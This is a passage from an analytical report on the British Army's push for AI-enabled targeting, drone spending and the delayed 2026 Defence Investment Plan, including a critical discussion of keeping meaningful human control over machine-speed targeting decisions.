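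The old rate of 24 targets a day also suggests that engagement time was not the main constraint. At 16 minutes each, 24 targets take less than six and a half hours, even one after another. The rest of the day presumably went on planning, waiting and moving information between teams. Software that removes those delays is valuable, but delays would return in combat, where, unlike in an exercise, an enemy would be trying to jam the network and shell the headquarters.

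Walker also gave no British figure for losses. He did give one for Ukraine, telling the January conference that its forces were killing about seven for every one they lost. That ratio is close to the relative measure of lethality that Reynolds and Watling recommend. A comparable ratio from British exercises against a capable opposing force would be far more informative than another figure for time saved.

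The results for ordinary units were more modest. In June 2025 Walker said that the Army's new training system had cut by 33% the time battlegroups took to fire at a target after detecting it. That made them about one and a half times as fast, compared with four times for the corps headquarters. He acknowledged that not all soldiers were "experiencing this transformation yet".

Outside assessments raise doubts about how widely the new methods have spread. Walker said in 2025 that the Army had trained more than 3,000 drone pilots and would train another 6,000 within a year. But Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher, writes in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that the Army has "several hundred trained tactical drone operators", probably less than half a percent of the force. He puts Ukraine's training output at 5,000 in a year. Britain is unlikely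 to have planned to train more combat drone operators than Ukraine, so the two men are probably counting different things. Flying a small drone to look over a hill takes much less training than using one to hit a moving vehicle under jamming.

In The i Paper's *How the UK will fight wars in the age of 'killer robots'* (2026), Noah Sylvia, another RUSI researcher, described a more basic problem. Some essential military software is decades old and its parts "don't connect to each other", so the ministry has to modernise it before it can add AI. Knighton (2026), the head of the armed forces and Walker's superior, was also more cautious than Walker. Two weeks before Walker called ASGARD a "digital juggernaut", Knighton praised it in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* as one of several impressive uses of AI, but said that these uses "remain small scale and to some extent experimental".

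The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, has planned a report on the investment plan. The NAO's *Affordability of the MoD's investment plan* (2026) sets out the report's scope, which is whether the ministry can deliver its commitments within its budgets. The report would help to establish whether the Army can afford the munitions its headquarters can now use, but it would not check the exercise results.

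### Human control at machine speed

In June 2026 Walker said that ASGARD was laying the groundwork for a headquarters built around agentic AI, in which people "increasingly get to say yes or no". Agentic AI carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. Staff officers traditionally gather information, work out options and recommend one to the commander. In the headquarters Walker described, software would do more of that work and people would approve or reject the results.

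This is compatible with British policy, mainly because the policy is so flexible. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry's later AI rulebook, *JSP 936 Part 1*, makes such involvement the means of exercising "meaningful human control". UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, objected that the 2022 phrase "could mean almost anything", because the ministry had not explained how to judge what a given context required.

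Knighton restated the policy in June 2026, saying that humans, not machines, are accountable for decisions about lethal force. This does not guarantee that a human will choose each strike, because a commander can be accountable for a strike that a machine chose. Charles Clover of the Financial Times, quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, said there must always be a human in the loop, but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions in exceptional circumstances. ASGARD kept a person in the loop in 2025, though according to press reports cited by Drone Wars UK it was technically capable of running without one.

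Critics argue that human approval can become a formality even while it is still required. Drone Wars UK thinks faster targeting reduces people to "rubber-stamping the output of the machine". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, attributes the problem to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily), short decision times and the gap between human and machine speed.

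Walker's figures do not show whether this is happening in the ARRC. At 240 targets a day, a new one arrives every six minutes. One officer handling them all would have little time to question any of them, but ten officers sharing the work would have an hour for each. An officer who has the drone footage and the reasons for the recommendation is also much better placed to refuse it than one who has only a label on a map. Plans are harder to check than individual targets, because a bad assumption can affect every part of an operation. Walker joked that he did not know what the staff would do with the 71 hours they had saved on planning, but it would be sensible to start by spending a few of them checking the plan.

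The Army could test human control in its exercises by feeding false targets into the system and counting how many the staff reject. Walker reported no such results in June 2026. In that speech and those of June 2025 and January 2026, he treated AI almost entirely as an advantage and did not discuss how it might misidentify a target or how an enemy might deceive it. Three conference speeches are a limited sample, and he was also due to close the Army's own conference on the subject, according to the Centre for Army Leadership's *Leadership and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The head of the RAF, Sir Harv Smyth, has put more stress on the limits, insisting in Forces News' *Airpower* that technology must enhance human judgement and not replace it.

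Walker has warned that enemies quickly learn to defeat new tactics, so his silence about countermeasures to targeting software is odd. ARI describe several that would work, including corrupting the data the software learns from and feeding it misleading inputs. If an enemy succeeded, a faster headquarters could waste its munitions more quickly or attack the wrong people.

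## Autumn 2025 to late 2026: the delayed funding plan and Walker's comments on money

Whether the Army can buy enough munitions for its faster headquarters depends on the defence budget. The reviewers costed their recommendations against the government's plan to raise defence spending to 2.5% of GDP and then, if economic conditions allowed, to 3%. In their preface, they called the programme "affordable over ten years" on those terms, but warned that the country might have to go faster.

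Barrons told the Defence Committee in July 2026 that, under the spending profile the reviewers started with in 2024, their ideas would have come with "enormous cuts". The prospect of 3%, which he credited largely to President Trump's effect on NATO, made the ideas "broadly implementable", but would bring the forces only to "a minimal place" by about 2035. It also brought almost no new money in the first two years.

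By August 2025, about two months after the review, officials had reworked the figures, added new commitments and brought others forward, because a Russian attack on NATO by 2030 now seemed possible. Barrons put the resulting funding gap at about £24 billion over four years. The MP Alex Baker objected that Barrons had told her the review was a costed plan and could not now say the money was too little. He replied that it was costed over ten years and that the world had become more dangerous since. That is a fair answer, but the reviewers' assurance did not cover the possibility that a programme affordable over ten years could cost too much in its first four.

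### Walker's spending split and the appeal to investors

In June 2025, before the gap was public, Walker told the Land Warfare Conference that he "could not be more pleased" with the promise of at least £1 billion for the digital targeting web. He wanted a bigger change in the Army's own equipment budget, nearly all of which went on crewed machines. He proposed spending half on them and half on the attritable and consumable systems that would supply the other 80% of the Army's lethality.

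That split works only if a pound spent on uncrewed and single-use systems buys four times as much lethality as a pound spent on crewed ones. Walker's helicopter example implies a ratio of more than eleven to one, so the split was cautious by his own reckoning.

He also hoped to draw in money from outside the defence budget. He said the government's spending commitment, which he gave as 2.6% of GDP, was only part of the opportunity, and that defence should become "a great place for venture and private equity to invest in". Many drone technologies also have civilian uses, so companies can sell them to more customers. He put the potential market at around £70 billion over ten years for drones and £28 billion for one-way effectors. Those figures cover all potential spending, and British firms would win only part of it.

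Private investors can pay to develop a drone or build a factory before the Army places an order. They do so because they expect the order to come. By paying early, they can speed up a purchase and take on some of the risk, but the Army still has to pay for what it buys.

### The year without a plan

The government had promised to turn the review into funded programmes through a Defence Investment Plan (DIP). RUSI's *The Curious Case of the Delayed Investment Plan* says that ministers first meant to publish the plan soon after the review, then in the autumn of 2025, then before Christmas, and that by June 2026 the deadline had become the NATO summit in July. According to Xinhua's *British defence secretary resigns over military spending dispute*, Healey said the ministry had finished assessing in January what the forces needed and what it would cost.

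The remaining argument was about money. The BBC report *Criticism of complacency on defence spending will sting government* cited a shortfall of £28 billion over four years, somewhat more than Barrons's figure. The government could find more money sooner or decide what to cut. Barrons said the government went over this choice "three times a week" from September until the announcement.

Healey resigned as Defence Secretary on 11 June 2026. Chatham House's *John Healey’s resignation highlights profound strategic failure in the UK government’s approach* (2026) quotes his letter to the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. Healey wrote that Starmer had been "unable", and the Treasury "unwilling", to commit the resources the country needed, and that the coming plan fell "well short". His successor, Dan Jarvis, published the plan on 30 June.

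The delay hurt the companies and investors whom Walker had been courting. Barrons said that for a year almost no money was spent on anything that was not already in the programme. Small firms that had expected orders found that a sale might be four years away, and some closed or went to America or Germany for funding. Investors in the City, who had been ready to help, "started to wander off". Robertson also said that companies had failed, but neither man put a number on the losses.

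Walker spoke again about a week before the plan appeared and less than a fortnight after Healey's resignation, which he did not mention. In the speech, published by the British Army, he said that money and technology were "increasingly aligning" behind the Army's transformation, and that the Army had spent £300 million on attritable and consumable systems in the previous six months. He repeated the 50:50 split more loosely, saying that he would "like to get to a point" where it applied to capital spending and that the shift had to be "unmistakable" by 2030. He conceded that defence was not yet an easy or welcoming place for investors. He said their money would "amplify" the funding in the plan, not replace it.

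### What the plan gives the Army

The Ministry of Defence plans to spend £298 billion over the four years to 2029–30, £15 billion more than the government agreed in 2025. An official quoted in Kemp's *UK Defence Investment Plan* said that £11.6 billion of the increase was new cash from the Treasury. Even the full £15 billion would cover only half to two-thirds of the reported gap. Spending reaches 2.7% of GDP in 2027–28 and is still at that level at the end of the decade. The government left the funding for 3% to the next spending review.

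The nuclear deterrent gets the largest share of the budget, at £63.6 billion. Land equipment and programmes get £19.2 billion, slightly more than the Navy gets for non-nuclear ones and well below the £27.8 billion for air.

Jarvis also announced more than £5 billion for autonomous systems. The table groups the items for which the ministry gave a price, which add up to about £4.8 billion.

| Main user | Items | Amount | Share |
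|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Uncrewed ships and submarines, carrier drones, minehunting, seabed systems | £2.88bn | 60% |
| Army | Surveillance drones, drones to fly with Apaches, ground vehicles, expendable drones and weapons | £1.08bn | 22% |
| RAF | Autonomous jets | £0.30bn | 6% |
| Shared | Uncrewed Systems Centre, one-way attack drones, air-launched drones | £0.57bn | 12% |

Minehunting alone gets £1.1 billion, as much as all the Army's items combined. The Army's largest item is £400 million for cheap, expendable systems, some of which will go to the Royal Marines' commandos and to special forces. The Army also gets £310 million for surveillance drones to replace the ageing Watchkeeper, £220 million for the Apache drones and £150 million to start building uncrewed ground vehicles.

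Only part of the £5 billion is new. In 2025 the UK Government promised £5 billion for drones and laser weapons together. Lasers and similar weapons now have a separate £490 million, so if the two promises cover comparable periods, the total promised has risen by about a tenth.

Jarvis put the Army's new money for drones and ASGARD at £1.6 billion. The ministry's list for land includes about £9.8 billion for crewed vehicles, guns, rocket launchers and helicopters. That is roughly £6 for crewed systems for every £1 for drones and the network, far from Walker's 50:50 split.

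The comparison slightly understates the plan's spending on consumables, because it leaves out missiles, rockets and shells, which the ministry budgets for separately. But to close the gap, the Army would need about £8.2 billion of the £11.1 billion set aside for all three services' munitions, and the Navy and RAF need expensive missiles too. Walker wanted the shift to be clear by 2030. On these figures, it will have started by then, but the Army will still be spending mostly on crewed machines.

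### The tenfold target and the targeting web

The government now attaches a sum to the tenfold target: "over £20bn to rapidly multiply the Army's lethality by ten times". This is close to the entire land budget and includes armoured vehicles that the Army ordered years before the review. The government has thus counted existing programmes towards the target and added a much smaller amount of new money. The land chapter gives no date for reaching the target and no way of measuring it.

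The timetable is a bigger problem for Walker's goal of tripling fighting power by 2030, because the ministry plans to complete the new vehicles and guns between 2030 and 2035. The new radios and data systems that would extend ASGARD's network to the whole Army are planned for the same period, as is the growth to 76,000 regular soldiers. The ministry hopes to spend at least £36 billion on land capabilities in those five years, about 50% more per year than it plans to spend before 2030. It has not yet allocated that money to particular contracts.

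The targeting web gets £1.8 billion, well above the £1 billion that had pleased Walker, and another £5.5 billion goes to the networks and computing beneath it. The ministry expected a first version of the secure cloud for secret data later in 2026. But it now expects the web to reach "full operating capability" in the early 2030s, whereas the reviewers wanted the web delivered in 2027. A useful but incomplete web could still arrive in 2027. Barrons told MPs that he would have moved faster on the web because he did not think it "really difficult".

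### Ambition, money and pace

Before the plan appeared, Barrons told BFBS Forces News that the Army had "a great narrative" and knew what it needed to do. He said it had the money for "about the first 20%" and needed perhaps another £500 million a year to move faster. He may have meant the first 20% of the work or the crewed 20% of the 20-40-40 mix.

Jarvis's £1.6 billion comes to £400 million a year. If all of it is additional, that is most of what Barrons had asked for. But it is less than the Army's recent rate of spending on attritable and consumable systems, which by Walker's figures was £300 million in six months, or £600 million a year, though some of that may have come from other budgets. Walker also wanted hundreds of millions of pounds a year to go through Task Force Rapstone, which gets an extra £50 million for the first year.

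Barrons was still unhappy with the plan a week after its publication. He welcomed the drones but said he would have put more into them. He argued that Russia, rather than the British government, would decide when Britain had to be ready, and said the year lost to the delay was "profoundly dangerous" if war could come in 2030. The plan also left out most of a £60–80 billion backlog in airfields, ports, housing and other infrastructure.

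Boxer, Ajax and Challenger 3 get £4.4 billion, but the Army had ordered all three before the review. The new vehicle projects are much smaller, such as the £500 million or so for replacing Land Rovers and buying a six-wheeled armoured vehicle. These figures fit two different descriptions of the spending. Kemp, writing for the defence publisher Shephard, found large sums for future aircraft and ships but fewer big-ticket items for the Army's vehicles. Janes quoted a ministry official who said "We're spending like crazy" on Boxer, Ajax and Challenger 3.

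Cornish (2026), in *Putting the British Army Back on its Feet*, assessed the Army's plan before the government had said how it would pay for it. He found the plan clear and coherent, with a sensible balance between mass and technology, and described the existing Army as close to "threadbare". He mainly argued that there is no "lite" version of the plan, because Britain has promised NATO a corps and the plan sets out what a corps needs. He said that anyone who proposed cutting the reconnaissance vehicles or delaying artillery ammunition by five years would in effect be arguing for a different army without describing it.

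The ministry, by contrast, calls its investment plan "deliberately scalable", to be adapted to need and available funding. Cornish is right that a corps without enough shells or vehicles may not be able to do its job. But an army can reach the same design later, and the government has largely chosen to do that. For several more years, the corps will therefore be weaker than the one Britain has promised.

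The government defended the plan partly by pointing to the amount of spending. In the UK Government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, Jarvis called the £5 billion the country's largest ever investment in drone warfare. The ministry also expects its budget to be 27% higher in real terms in 2029–30 than in 2023–24. Its stronger argument is that it will control projects more tightly. It says it inherited 49 major projects, of which 47 were late or over budget, and it will now start new work only once its chief accounting officer judges the work affordable. The Army may benefit more from a smaller programme that survives than from a larger one that ministers later cancel.

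Economics Observatory's *Does the UK's defence investment plan deliver?* criticised the government for giving figures for only four of the ten years. The ministry replies that it expects to buy technology that has not been invented yet. That is reasonable for drones, but much less so for soldiers and armoured vehicles, which take years to recruit or build. Chatham House's *Will NATO be convinced by the UK Defence Investment Plan?* (2026) was more favourable about the plan's contents, arguing that they would make Britain a more attractive partner for its allies, but it found no clear path to the spending targets.

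### "Consent to sacrifices"

The ministers had changed again by the autumn. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as Prime Minister and Wes Streeting had replaced Jarvis. Healey, who had accused the Treasury of refusing to pay, returned to government as Chancellor.

In October Walker told about 700 soldiers at Catterick Garrison that political leaders were going to try to explain that citizens "have got to consent to sacrifices to prioritise defence and security". Forces News' *Britons must prepare to make sacrifices for war* presented this as a warning from Walker himself. In substance it was, though he described it as something politicians would have to explain. He named no spending figure, tax or cut in the reported remarks.

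That care reflects his position as a serving chief. He can argue for more money when he advises ministers in private, but they decide the budget and answer to Parliament for it, and by convention he supports their decision in public. He can describe the threat, say what his soldiers need and explain how he would divide the money he has, but he cannot easily call the total inadequate because that would set him publicly against the ministers he serves. Barrons, who is retired, was free to tell MPs that the government "won't" find more money, "not can't", and Healey published his criticism as he resigned. Walker's public optimism about funding is therefore weak evidence of his private view.

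A week later, in Forces News' *Defence Secretary backs Army chief's 'powerful' nation must make sacrifices speech*, Streeting said he "fully" endorsed the speech and wanted the heads of all the services in front of microphones as well as troops. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, called it a "powerful intervention". Both could support it partly because Walker had not said who should make the sacrifices. Streeting had told the Labour conference in September that defence spending involved trade-offs, but that making people poorer would not make the country stronger.

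The public is also divided on how to fund higher defence spending. An Ipsos poll found that more than half of Britons supported an increase. Of those, 37% wanted the money to come from other departments and 36% from general taxation. If support for an increase stood at 55%, only about a fifth of the whole population would favour each method. Healey was due to set out his choices in a Budget on 28 October.

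On 17 November, the Ministry of Defence's *Army buys hundreds more drones and electronic warfare kit* (2026) announced a smaller decision, to spend £25 million on equipment to strengthen NATO's eastern flank. That is about a twelfth of what Walker said the Army had spent on attritable and consumable systems in the six months to June.
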